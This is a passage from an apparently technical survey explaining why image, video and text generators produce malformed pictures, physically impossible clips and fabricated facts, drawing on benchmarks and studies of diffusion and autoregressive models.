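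Lu and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of rows of 8 or 16 brackets, where a row was valid if it had an even number of left brackets. This rule is unusually hard to learn from parts of the picture, because seeing any 14 brackets in a row of 16 tells you nothing about either of the other two, although seeing 15 tells you the last one. They trained a UNet, a common type of denoising network, on 5% of the valid rows of 16. It soon drew clear brackets, but only half of its rows obeyed the rule, as would be expected if it chose each bracket at random, and it did no better by the end of training. With rows of 8, it eventually memorised the training pictures, but about a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

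In another test, each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had to have the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule. Lu and colleagues withheld 200 of these and trained two models on the rest. About 90% of the pictures from a transformer, the type of network that most language models also use, obeyed the rule, compared with 20.6% of those from a UNet. But almost all of the valid pictures repeated combinations from the training set, and less than 0.5% of either model's pictures showed a valid new one. Picking four digits at random would have produced a withheld combination 2% of the time, which suggests that the transformer reached 90% by memorising combinations rather than learning to add.

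The ratio changed along with these results. For the top-left digit, which occupies a quarter of the picture, the UNet's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high, but it fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, while its accuracy rose.

Both networks can use information from the whole image, so their design doesn't force them to work locally. Lu and colleagues attribute the tendency to do so to training, and they proved part of their explanation for a small two-layer network and rules like the one for brackets. If each output already depends only on its own position, adding a slight dependence on one other position brings no improvement, because that position alone carries no information about the right answer. Training proceeds by small improvements, so the network stays in this state. They also proved, using an approximation suited to early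 training, that a network with very small starting weights moves close to this state.

This explanation predicts that a network will learn a rule more easily if individual parts do carry information about one another, and another bracket test supports the prediction. Here, every bracket had to open and close properly, as in "(())()", so the first bracket had to be a left one and each bracket affected what could follow. The UNet went through a phase of producing invalid rows, but its ratio then fell and it produced valid rows that were not in the training set.

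Real writing lies between these cases, since a "q" narrows down the next letter much more than an "e" does. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on pictures of 1,000 common English words, it produced words such as "profesing" and "pubility" for a while before memorising the list. Generated Chinese characters had similar errors, combining real components in meaningless ways.

They also estimated the ratio in two large generators asked for a blackboard with formulas. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.93 in FLUX1, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.97 near the start of generation to 0.45 near the end. These figures are harder to interpret than those for brackets. In an ordinary picture, nearby pixels are the best guide to what a pixel should be, so even a perfect network might have a high ratio.

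### What the two explanations predict

The experiments with single numbers show that smoothing can cause failures by itself. A single number has no separate parts, so local generation cannot explain why a model produces 1.5.

The rows of 16 brackets are better evidence for local generation. Half of them were invalid, which is what we would expect if each bracket were generated independently. Interpolation could also produce invalid rows, because the most similar valid rows differ in two brackets, and changing only one of them breaks the rule. But we would then expect mostly valid rows and some invalid ones, as with the numbers.

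The pictures with two squares fit either explanation, as does a chessboard with two white kings. A blend of a high square and a low square could contain both, but so could a picture whose upper and lower halves developed separately. The number of denoising steps might help to separate the explanations, since Aithal and colleagues found that more steps meant fewer stray outputs in their simple data. Bhosale and colleagues found no such trend on chessboards, where the share of invalid boards varied between 62% and 70% as they increased the number of steps from 50 to 250. This is some reason to doubt that the invalid boards arise in the same way as the stray numbers.

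The explanations also differ on whether more data would help. Smoothing should decrease as the training set grows, and the experiments with shapes fit this. But the proofs of Lu and colleagues apply even with unlimited data, so more examples would not help a network leave the state they describe. A larger network of the same kind may be able to represent the rule and still fail to find it in training, so this is not quite approximation error either.

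It is not yet clear which explanation accounts for malformed hands. The position of one finger is a strong clue to where the next should be, which is not true of the brackets in the even-number test. If local generation is the cause, networks should therefore be able to learn to draw hands, though perhaps only after long training. Researchers could test this directly by measuring the local dependency ratio while a model draws hands and checking whether it is higher for hands that end up with six fingers. Lu and colleagues measured the ratio only for pictures of symbols and writing.

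The two faults may also overlap. If a network ignores distant pixels, its estimate for a finger stays the same however the rest of the hand changes, even where the true score would change sharply. In that sense, local generation is an extreme kind of smoothing that affects only some directions. But describing both faults as smoothing would hide a practical difference, since more data should help with one and may do nothing for the other.

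Neither fault has a clear counterpart in the invented meanings of PGGB. A model with a smooth score and a model that invents an acronym's meaning both assign probability to outputs that the data exclude. But smoothing misplaces the boundary of a pattern that appears thousands of times in the data, while an obscure acronym has no such pattern for the model to learn.

Avoiding smoothness altogether would not solve the problem because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a network that learned the exact score of its training images would only reproduce those images. To produce anything new, a generator has to fill some of the gaps between its examples, but it is difficult to fill only the gaps where a realistic image could exist.

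### How often current generators fail

Image generators are still weak at drawing hands. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, had people inspect 600 images that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX had made from deliberately complicated prompts. An image passed if most of the 23 people whose answers they used saw no defect. About half the images showed people or hands, and only 18 of these passed (roughly 6%), compared with 136 of the other half, which showed objects or scenes (roughly 45%). The images of people or hands that failed were not all malformed, because an artificial, computer-graphics look, a common complaint about Imagen, also counted as a defect.

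*Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower measure, the rate of anatomical errors in images of people. The study used 500 prompts written by a language model, most of which call for specific gestures, full-body poses, or contact with an object or between parts of the body. Human raters found anatomical errors in 45.2% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 97.5% of SDXL's. On 1,250 descriptions of dancers, acrobats, actors and similar subjects, an AI judge found severe errors in 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's images. SDXL dates from 2023 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024, so newer models may do better. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of labelled faults in generated images, and hand faults are the most common label in all five.

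More recent figures for lettering come from CVTG-2K, a test in which each prompt asks for two to five separate pieces of text. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026) reports scores of 82.9% for Qwen-Image and 94.8% for SenseNova-U1.5 on the English prompts. The score is the share of words rendered correctly, so Qwen-Image gets about one word in six wrong and SenseNova-U1.5 about one in nineteen. Accuracy falls as prompts ask for more pieces of text. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its model's score drops from 89.2% with two pieces to 85.7% with five.

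Leading commercial models score worse under stricter counts. *WeGenBench* (2026) compares the characters in a picture with those the user requested. GPT-Image-2 produced 85% of the requested characters, but only 52% of the characters in its pictures matched the request. For Nano-banana-2, the figures were 82% and 43%. The unmatched characters include typos and any extra text, so a correctly spelled shop sign that nobody requested would presumably count against the model even though it isn't malformed.

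*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that errors get worse in longer texts, and that one tested model often drew individual characters correctly but got words wrong. Local generation would produce this pattern, but so would small, scattered errors from any cause. If each letter has a 97% chance of being right, a five-letter word comes out right only about 86% of the time.

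## Why generated videos break physical and temporal order

A video can contain every fault of a still image, since any frame may show a six-fingered hand or a misspelt sign. The sequence can also be impossible even when each frame looks fine on its own, as when a ball is on a table in one frame and on a shelf in the next. Objects in a video have to persist, keep their number and shape, and move as real objects do. *WorldModelBench* (2025), a test of video generators, turns these requirements into five yes-or-no checks on whether objects move without a force, deform irregularly, pass through one another or float when they should fall, and whether liquids flow naturally.

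### Faults that need more than one frame

Rawte, Jain and colleagues (2025) sorted faulty videos into five categories in *ViBe*. They gave captions of ordinary photographs to ten open text-to-video models, most of which produced clips only a second long. Annotators labelled each of 3,782 faulty clips with its most prominent fault. The table lists these categories alongside the types of error described earlier.

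| ViBe category | What goes wrong | Type of error | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing subject | A subject or part of one disappears during the clip | Physical violation | 362 |
| Omission error | Something in the prompt never appears | Prompt mismatch | 1,053 |
| Numeric variability | The number of subjects differs from the prompt | Prompt mismatch, and also a physical violation if the number changes during the clip | 519 |
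| Subject dysmorphia | A subject's shape, size or orientation is distorted | Malformed output if one frame shows it, physical violation if the subject changes between frames | 755 |
| Visual incongruity | The clip combines impossible elements or breaks a natural law | Malformed output or physical violation | 1,093 |

A subject vanishing partway through a clip is the only one of these errors that always takes more than one frame to detect. In one example, a clip generated from a prompt for three men on a beach begins with three men and ends with two. When a prompt for two road workers produces a clip that shows only one throughout, the mistake is visible in any single frame.

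Some clips contain both kinds of fault. For the prompt "A train heading for a curve in the track", one model produced two frames of empty track, then a train suddenly appearing, and finally a train standing at right angles to the rails. The last frame would be malformed even as a still picture, but the sudden appearance is visible only across frames. ViBe gives the whole clip one label, visual incongruity. It would probably label the bending carriage on the Glenfinnan Viaduct subject dysmorphia.

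The collection includes only clips with faults, so the clip counts are not error rates. Most categories also contain almost exactly 70 clips from each of several models, which looks more like a quota than a measure of how often each fault occurs.

Other researchers use "hallucination" for video errors that have nothing to do with time. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven generators, now fairly old, with 1,650 prompts. Its automatic judge takes five frames from each clip and compares each frame with the prompt separately. This measures whether the clip matches the prompt, so a clip in which a ball jumps from a table to a shelf could pass. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 68%. The generators had most trouble with counting and spatial relations, as image generators do. They also struggled with prompts that called for a change of scene, on which the best model scored 54%.

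### Frames without a record of the scene

A physics simulator can't lose a ball by accident, because it keeps a record of the scene apart from the picture. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, describe this in two steps:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δ · F(zₜ)

Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the record at time t, with each object's position and velocity, F is the law of motion, and δ is the time between frames. R renders frame Iₜ from the record. If the ball rolls behind a wall, it disappears from the frame but stays in the record, so it comes out on the other side. Kang and colleagues call a video physically coherent if some series of records that obeys the law could have produced it.

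A video diffusion model doesn't have to compute a record of the objects in a scene to generate its frames, so nothing in its design guarantees that the ball in one frame is the same object as the ball in the next. According to *Physics-Informed Video Generation via Mixture-of-Experts Latent Alignment* (2026), developers mainly optimise these models for appearance and agreement with the prompt, so the models learn physical regularities only implicitly.

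In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how one model sets a moving object's path. They prompted a small version of the open model Wan 2.1 to generate a video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. The model denoises a clip in 50 steps, and the ball's path is largely fixed after about five. At first, each frame has several candidate positions for the ball. The frames influence one another through attention, which determines how much each patch of the clip draws on every other patch. Once the ball's position settles in a few frames, the other frames give that position more attention and adjust to it.

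Attention weakens with distance across the picture because of how the network encodes position. If a falling ball travels a long way between two frames, the network may favour a wrong position in the second frame that is closer to where the ball was in the first. If an implausible position settles early, it can suppress better ones in neighbouring frames. In the finished video, the ball may bounce in mid-air, float or suddenly freeze.

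Two interventions support this account. When the researchers switched off a small group of attention units whose activity followed the ball's path, the motion collapsed. Switching off many other units changed the ball's size or had no visible effect. The researchers also made attention fall off more slowly with distance, which improved the physics of the generated videos. However, most of the detailed analysis concerns one small model and one bouncing ball, and videos of smoke or pouring water may fail in different ways. The fault resembles the one that garbles lettering in images, since in both cases one part of the output is generated with too little influence from distant parts.

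### Copying the nearest example

A generator could keep a ball the same size and colour in every frame but move it in a way no real ball moves. To find out whether generators learn laws of motion, Kang and colleagues trained their own on clips from a two-dimensional simulator, which gave them the correct motion for every clip. In the simplest clips, a ball crosses the picture at constant speed. In others, two balls collide or one ball falls in an arc. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. Its error is the average difference between the ball's velocity in the generated clip and in the simulator.

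For constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model tested on all three kinds of motion had an error of 0.012 after training on three million clips. This was nearly as low as the 0.010 measured on the simulator's own videos. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error there of 0.433 with 30,000 training clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

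These models' failures suggest that they were imitating training clips. When a model trained only on fast balls was given the first frames of a slow ball, it tended to speed the ball up. When the training set also included mirror images, in which balls moved the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the given frames. In another test, every ball in the training set was red and every square was blue. The model then turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases.

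Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the nearest training case instead of learning a general rule. Colour matters most in determining the nearest case, followed by size, velocity and shape. "Nearest" is a loose term, though. A ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so the reversals must come from some other resemblance between the clips.

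The models could do more than copy when their training data surrounded the new case, but they made errors when the gap in the data was wide. A model trained without speeds from 1.25 to 3.75 pushed balls in that range towards the slow or fast speeds it had seen. With a narrower gap, the model generated most of the missing speeds correctly. The wide-gap failure is the reverse of the fault that score smoothing causes in images, because here a blend of the training speeds would have been correct and the model failed to produce it.

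The model could also handle most new combinations of familiar objects after training on enough data. Kang and colleagues built busier scenes from four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. Human viewers judged 67% of the clips with new combinations physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

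### Laws that models apply only some of the time

A 2026 evaluation by Huberman and colleagues, cited in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), also found that video models could not extrapolate basic mechanics. But *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that generators can learn quite subtle laws from video.

They adapted six existing generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes. The 5,206 training clips came from a simulation, and the training penalised differences from those clips but contained no separate penalty for breaking a physical law. Beforehand, none of the six could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, five of them reproduced a fine detail of real pendulums, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

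T(θ₀) ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ₀²/16)

In this formula, T is the time for one full swing, θ₀ is the widest angle in radians, and T₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. The nonlinear effects that cause this difference made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement in the training clips. The researchers tested for the difference by releasing the lamp from an angle with no earthquake, a situation absent from the training clips.

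This is compatible with the failures outside the training range, because Kang and colleagues trained small models from scratch, while the pendulum experiments began with large generators already trained on a great deal of other video. But it does show that a model can fail to follow a physical law it has learned. One of the adapted generators, Hunyuan, left the lamp frozen at 60° when given only a single frame. When given two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing, and the period lengthened with the angle as it should. Hunyuan could reproduce the law but had failed to predict from one frame that the lamp was about to fall. The adapted generators also reproduced continuous motion better than brief impacts, such as a rocking block striking the ground.

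Esmati and colleagues found further evidence of unused information. They took test videos that show either possible or impossible events and ran three generators backwards, from the finished video to noise, recording the networks' internal states. They then trained a simple classifier on these states to predict whether a new video was physically plausible. It was right about 81% of the time for the best of the three generators, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method did no better than chance on the compressed videos that the networks receive as input, so the networks themselves must compute the information.

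As with the right answers that researchers decoded from language models, this doesn't show that the generators could easily have used the information.

### How current generators score

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested four video generators on 65 prompts that describe small physical experiments, such as dropping a tennis ball onto a pillow. A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, wrote yes-or-no questions about each prompt and then answered them from the clip. For the tennis ball, the questions might cover whether there is a ball, whether the grabber releases it, and whether the pillow dents when the ball lands. The table gives the share of questions answered "yes".

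| Generator | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Veo 3 | 98% | 78% | 68% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 93% | 56% | 46% |
| Wan 2.1 | 86% | 53% | 46% |

All four models are much better at showing the right objects than at making them behave correctly. Cosmos, which its developers built specifically to simulate the physical world, does no better on physics than Wan. The physics score counts prompt mismatches as well as physical violations, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that the other 31% of answers revealed broken physical laws. If the grabber never lets go of the ball, for example, every question about the landing automatically counts as a failure.

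*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks generated videos of 1,115 scenes, from slicing a tomato to chemical reactions, with eight yes-or-no questions per scene. The correct answer is "yes" half the time, so guessing would score 50%. Four open generators scored between 68% and 73%, averaged over two automatic judges. They did best on the number of objects and worst on appearance, which includes changes in a material or its surface.

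### Judges that expect the ordinary

The accuracy of these scores depends on the automatic judges that produce them. Pothiraj and colleagues compared two judges with human answers to the same questions. The better one, GPT-5.5, gave answers that matched people's on 88% of questions about objects, but only 63% about actions and 65% about physics. The judges tended to answer "yes". In one clip, smoke shot sideways out of burning paper, but an earlier model, GPT-5, described it as rising with a slight drift. That description fits how smoke usually behaves but not what the clip showed, so it was itself a factual fabrication. When people answered the questions instead of GPT-5, the correlation between the benchmark's scores and viewers' overall ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.80.

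*TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias using 150 real videos, each paired with a generated one that starts from the same frame but contains a clear physical violation. Vision-language models had to say whether the events were realistic and why, and people checked whether each explanation matched the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best existing model tested, was right about every real video but only 41% of the generated ones. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the real videos and 33% of the generated ones.

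Motamed and colleagues trained an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, to follow objects from frame to frame, which mostly shifted its errors from implausible videos to real ones. Its score on implausible videos rose from 3% to 53%, but its score on real videos fell from 99% to 47%. Across both sets, it was right half the time, compared with 71% for Gemini. A test that used only implausible videos would have ranked LLaVA-NeXT above Gemini.

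Narrow questions may help judges, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. When Meng and colleagues replaced each specific question with "Is this video physically plausible?", accuracy fell to between 47% and 49%. But they still scored the answers against the original questions, half of which called for "yes" and half for "no", so even a perfect judge that gave each video a single verdict would have scored about 50%. Even with the specific questions, the judges' scores correlated only weakly with those of human viewers, at 0.29 or less.

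Automatic sorting of video errors is no more reliable. The best classifier Rawte and colleagues trained assigned clips to the right ViBe category 34.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common category would have been right for about 29% of the collection.

### Impossible events on request

Tilak, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *BRITE* that judges make these mistakes because they learn from similar material to generators, so both favour what normally happens. This is a particular problem for their benchmark, which asks generators for impossible events, so they used two human annotators instead.

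One BRITE example calls for a person to jump off a cliff and float upwards, so a video showing this succeeds and a realistic fall fails. The same video would fail the gravity check in WorldModelBench if the user had asked only for someone jumping off a cliff. Whether a video contains a physical violation therefore depends on the request as well as on the laws of physics, just as a dragon on the viaduct is not a mistake if the user requested it. The exception covers only what the user requested, so the floating jumper should still have the same face and the same number of arms at the end of the clip.

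Tilak and colleagues tested five commercial generators on 100 prompts, with separate questions about the subject, action, background and sound. Runway Gen 4.5 scored highest overall at 84%, followed by Sora 2 at 77% and Veo 3.1 at 76%. Runway's lead is misleading because Runway produces no sound and was not scored on the audio questions, which were among the hardest. Without those questions, the simple averages are 85% for Sora 2, 83% for Runway and 82% for Veo.

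The generators usually showed the right subject, with an average score of 90%, but showed the requested action only 59% of the time. They did worst on changes to the flow of time, such as broken glass reassembling itself. These scores are somewhat generous because the annotators ignored brief glitches and gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt.

Copying the nearest training case could explain failures on both ordinary and impossible prompts. It could lead a generator to reverse a slow ball, which breaks the law of inertia, or to make the jumper fall when the user asked for floating, which obeys gravity but contradicts the prompt. This explanation is still a conjecture for commercial generators, because Tilak and colleagues used them through public interfaces and could not trace failures to anything inside the models.

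## Separating the medium from the type of model and the type of error

Most experiments on factual fabrication used autoregressive models that write text, while most on malformed output and physical violations used diffusion models that make images or video. Comparing the two groups directly can't show whether the failures differ because of the medium, the type of model or the type of error. Less common combinations help separate these factors: diffusion models that write text, autoregressive models that make images, and well-formed images with factual errors.

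### Diffusion models that write text

A diffusion language model begins with a row of masked tokens instead of noise. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps the most certain predictions and leaves the rest masked, until the row is full. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the middle, and each prediction can use words on both sides.

If writing from left to right caused fabrication, diffusion language models should fabricate less. Guo and Tan (2026) tested this in *Lost in Diffusion* with two pairs of models. In the first pair, the diffusion model LLaDA and the autoregressive Llama 3 have the same size, similar architectures and similar scores on general tests. The second pair is more closely matched, because the developers of the diffusion model Dream started from the trained weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5. The main comparison used models straight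 after pretraining.

The models answered 5,000 questions that another AI model had written from Wikipedia articles. They also had to describe 2,000 nonexistent species and medicines, whose names Guo and Tan made by recombining real ones. In the table, the share of all questions answered wrongly is 100% minus the shares answered correctly and refused.

| Model | Type | Wrong, of questions answered | Wrong, of all questions | Invented names treated as real |
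|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 85.9% | 61.0% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 89.1% | 72.8% | 94.1% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 67.0% | 98.5% |

Guo and Tan conclude that current diffusion language models are more prone to hallucination. LLaDA did worse than Llama 3 on every measure here, but the result for the closer pair, Dream and Qwen, depends on the measure. A larger share of Dream's answers were wrong, but it declined 27% of the questions and Qwen only 18%, so it gave fewer false answers in total. It also gave fewer correct ones (6% against 9%). Guo and Tan acknowledge that turning a model into a diffusion model changes its weights and therefore what it has stored, so Dream may simply have lost some facts.

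The results were mixed for models further trained as chatbots. LLaDA2.0-mini and its autoregressive counterpart, Ling-mini-2.0, were both wrong on about 90% of the questions they answered. LLaDA2.0-mini treated only 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0. But nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used the same stock phrase, and Guo and Tan could not tell whether the model was better at recognising unfamiliar names or had just learned to refuse more.

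The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but a model clearly doesn't have to write left to right to fabricate. This is expected from Kalai and colleagues' classification theorem, which doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes.

Diffusion did add some faults of its own. Annotators sorted 200 faulty outputs from LLaDA and Dream. In 60% of LLaDA's and 44% of Dream's, the text had partly collapsed into symbols that imitated the structure of language but had no content. In 38% of LLaDA's and 58% of Dream's, the text switched to an unrelated subject such as mathematics or programming. According to Guo and Tan, this happened because the model had already filled in a number or a programming keyword later in the text and then had to write words that led up to it. They describe the sample as broken outputs, so these percentages probably don't apply to false answers in general.

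The collapsed text is close to a written equivalent of a malformed image, and Guo and Tan regard it as unique to diffusion. The type of model, rather than the medium, may therefore explain some of the contrast between fluent false text and misshapen pictures.

Even models that share the label "diffusion" generate text in different ways. With the settings that Guo and Tan used, LLaDA filled in its tokens mostly from left to right, and raising the number of steps from 128 to 1,024 did not improve its longer texts. Dream used a freer order and improved with more steps, but it also went off topic more often.

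### Autoregressive models that draw

An autoregressive image generator turns a picture into tokens and predicts them in sequence. *Beyond Next-Token* (2025) describes how small errors can accumulate into visible artifacts because the generator continues from its own predictions. Other models predict a coarse version of the whole picture first and then progressively finer ones. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined the intermediate images of one such model, Infinity. Once a wrong action or layout was established at one scale, the finer scales usually added detail to the mistake instead of correcting it.

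Qiao and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a mismatch with the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about errors such as extra fingers. For prompt mismatch, a model's size seems to matter more than its type. On GenAI-Bench, which tests agreement with the prompt, they report overall scores of 0.729 for the diffusion model SDXL, 0.734 for the smallest version of the autoregressive model Infinity, and 0.796 for the largest version.

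*MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on malformed objects. People labelled faults in about 340,000 generated images, and the share of images with a fault ranged from 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3. Both are diffusion models, so knowing that an image came from a diffusion model is little help in predicting whether it is malformed.

Wang and colleagues then trained an automatic judge on the labels and used it to rank more generators, including unified models, which handle both text and images in one network. FLUX.1-dev and GPT-image-1, a unified model from OpenAI, were among the best, though even GPT-image-1 had significant faults. Two other unified models, Janus-Pro and Show-o, came last. The ranking is approximate because, in a test against human labels, the judge found only 64% of the faulty images, and 22% of the images it flagged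 were fine.

The ranking also can't isolate the effect of model type, since the generators differ in size, training data and much else. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like the one between Dream and Qwen for pictures of hands. A researcher could train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of equal size on the same photographs, such as the 5,000 clear ones that Aithal and colleagues used, and count the fingers in the images each generates. If both models drew six-fingered hands at similar rates, an explanation that depends on the score function would look too narrow, because an autoregressive model that predicts tokens doesn't learn one.

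### Well-formed pictures with false details

Sora's clip of the Glenfinnan Viaduct shows a second track that is well formed but wrong. If generators make such errors for the same reason that language models invent birthdays, the errors should be more common for subjects that appear rarely in the training data.

Several benchmarks indicate that image generators lack information about particular things. *TextTIGER* (2025) summarises two of them. On EntityDrawBench, which covers 250 named entities, generators lacked information about the less common ones. On KITTEN, which covers specific landmarks, plants and animals, models including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 often produced pictures with substantial inaccuracies or without essential features. According to *Unify-Agent* (2026), T2I-FactualBench showed similar weaknesses across several fields. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which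 diffusion models struggled with concepts that had fewer than 10,000 training examples.

These findings fit the prediction about rarity but test it only loosely. A closer test would count how many training pictures show each landmark and measure how the share of wrong details changes with that number. Nobody seems to have published such a curve yet. *WorldGenBench* (2025) could provide a rough substitute, because 732 of its 1,072 prompts concern history, culture and geography, with three for each of 244 countries and regions. Someone could compare the scores for frequently photographed countries with those for rarely photographed ones. But the prompts also require the generator to infer details that they don't mention, so a low score might come from poor reasoning rather than a missing fact.

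The curve for landmarks would probably look different from the one for birthdays. One sentence can state a birthday completely, but a photograph of a viaduct shows only one side of it and may not show the track. A picture also has to include many details at once. If a generator had an independent 95% chance of getting each of ten details right, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

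The wrong answers should also differ. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday has little basis for choosing one date over another. But viaducts have a lot in common, so an image generator trained on few pictures of Glenfinnan can draw a typical viaduct instead. Its mistakes would then be features common to other viaducts, such as the second track.

### The classification theorem applied to images

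One statistical account might still cover errors in birthdays, landmarks and hands. The classification theorem requires only a finite set of possible outputs, and digital images form such a set. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible 64-by-64 images in which each pixel is black or white. Kalai and colleagues don't apply the theorem to images, so this is an extrapolation from their work.

Nearly all of those 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pictures are meaningless static. One version of the theorem allows for this with a third set, for nonsense, alongside the valid outputs and the plausible errors. Nonsense counts as an error if the model generates it, but the classification test excludes it. The lower limit on the error rate is still twice the misclassification rate, minus |V|/|E| (the number of valid outputs divided by the number of plausible errors), minus the calibration term δ.

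The pictures of four handwritten digits that Lu and colleagues used are a good check on the theorem. The top two digits had to have the same sum as the bottom two, which is true of 670 of the 10,000 combinations. If each combination counts as one picture, there are 9,330 errors, and |V|/|E| is about 0.072. Suppose that a generator draws clear digits but picks all four at random. It gives every combination a probability of 1/10,000, which is below the theorem's threshold of 1/9,330, so the theorem's classifier rejects every valid picture. Valid pictures make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.072, or 92.8%, which is close to the true rate of 93.3%.

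The theorem gives no useful lower limit for the rows of 16 brackets, where a row is valid if it has an even number of left brackets. Half of the 65,536 possible rows are valid, so |V|/|E| is 1. A generator that picks every bracket at random again misclassifies half of the test, so the lower limit is 2 × 0.5 − 1, or zero, even though half of its rows are wrong. Both generators fail because they choose each part independently, but the theorem is informative about only one of them because the other task has so many valid outputs. Nobody knows the ratio of valid to invalid outputs for photographs of hands.

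The calibration term δ is another difficulty, because the argument that training keeps it small applies to training that directly raises the log-probability of the examples. Training a diffusion model to estimate noise is mathematically related, but the argument doesn't automatically apply to it. Many image generators also amplify the prompt's influence during generation, which deliberately moves their output away from the training distribution. The theorem remains true in these cases, but it would be uninformative if δ were large. The theorem fits autoregressive image models better, provided that they sample from their predicted probabilities unaltered.

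Even where the lower limit is informative, it doesn't identify a cause. A model can misclassify outputs for any of the reasons classifiers make mistakes, which differ between the standard examples. Getting an unseen birthday wrong is an estimation error. A smoothed score is closer to approximation error, because Aithal and colleagues' training data made the gaps between the clusters obvious and the network still blurred them.

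Local generation, in which a network denoises each part of a picture almost independently of the rest, also fits Kalai and colleagues' category of poor models. That category covers both models that cannot represent a pattern and models that could represent it but fit it badly.

The two causes overlap. Training on less data makes the score smoother, so smoothing partly results from having too few examples, even though the pattern in the examples is clear. The distinction is still useful because photographs of other hands can help a network draw a new hand, but other people's birthdays can't help it supply a missing birthday.

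The procedure that turns the network's estimates into a picture also affects the error rate. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares DDPM, the standard procedure, with DDIM, a common alternative that adds no fresh noise along the way. A sample drifting towards the midpoint between two clusters can get stuck there under DDIM, whereas the fresh noise in DDPM can move it away. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the choice of procedure and the number of steps affected counting errors in much the same way in a model trained on hands and in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The number of errors can therefore change while the trained network and its data stay the same, and a division into estimation and approximation error does not account for this.

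Neither cause is limited to one medium. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, makes an approximation error when it miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes what looks like estimation error in video models that predict the next frames of a game from the player's actions. These models sometimes violated the game's physics, for example by teleporting the ball in Pong back into play after a point, and they did so most often in situations that the training data covered poorly. The models also had unrelated faults. Some errors appeared as soon as the model compressed and restored a frame, before it had predicted anything, and in other cases the model largely ignored the player's action.

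For someone choosing safeguards, "too little data about this subject" is therefore a more useful description of a failure than "image hallucination". The invented birthday and the teleporting ball both fit that description, and the second track at Glenfinnan probably does too, but the sixth finger does not.

### Published claims of a common cause

Some researchers have claimed that failures in different media have the same origin. In *Review of Hallucination Understanding in Large Language and Vision Models*, Ho, Liang and Tao (2025) propose a single framework for text and images and conclude that hallucinations often stem from predictable patterns in the data and from inherited biases. This is plausible for many failures. Language models state false birthdays for people whose birthdays appear only once in the training data, and a video model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue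 balls into squares. But a "pattern in the data" can be almost anything, including too few examples, a misleading association or a popular myth, and each of these needs a different response. Patterns in the data also explain little about why image models draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, since the hands in the photographs have five. Ho and colleagues connect hallucinations to specific mechanisms at different stages of a model's development, so they don't really claim that there is one mechanism.

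Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim about models that describe images and models that generate them. They attribute the errors of both largely to insufficient or biased training data and to poor alignment between words and pictures. Poor alignment could explain why one model calls apples peaches and another draws pears when asked for peaches. It can't explain the invented meanings of PGGB, because no picture was involved, or the six-fingered hands from Aithal and colleagues' model, which received no words.

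Ruscio and Thompson made a much more specific proposal in the first version of their paper, from March 2026. They argued that language models and diffusion models both register when they can't handle an input but fail to act on that signal. A language model has to pick some token, so it produces fluent but false text, whereas a diffusion model can output any mixture of pixel values, so its uncertainty appears directly as a distorted picture.

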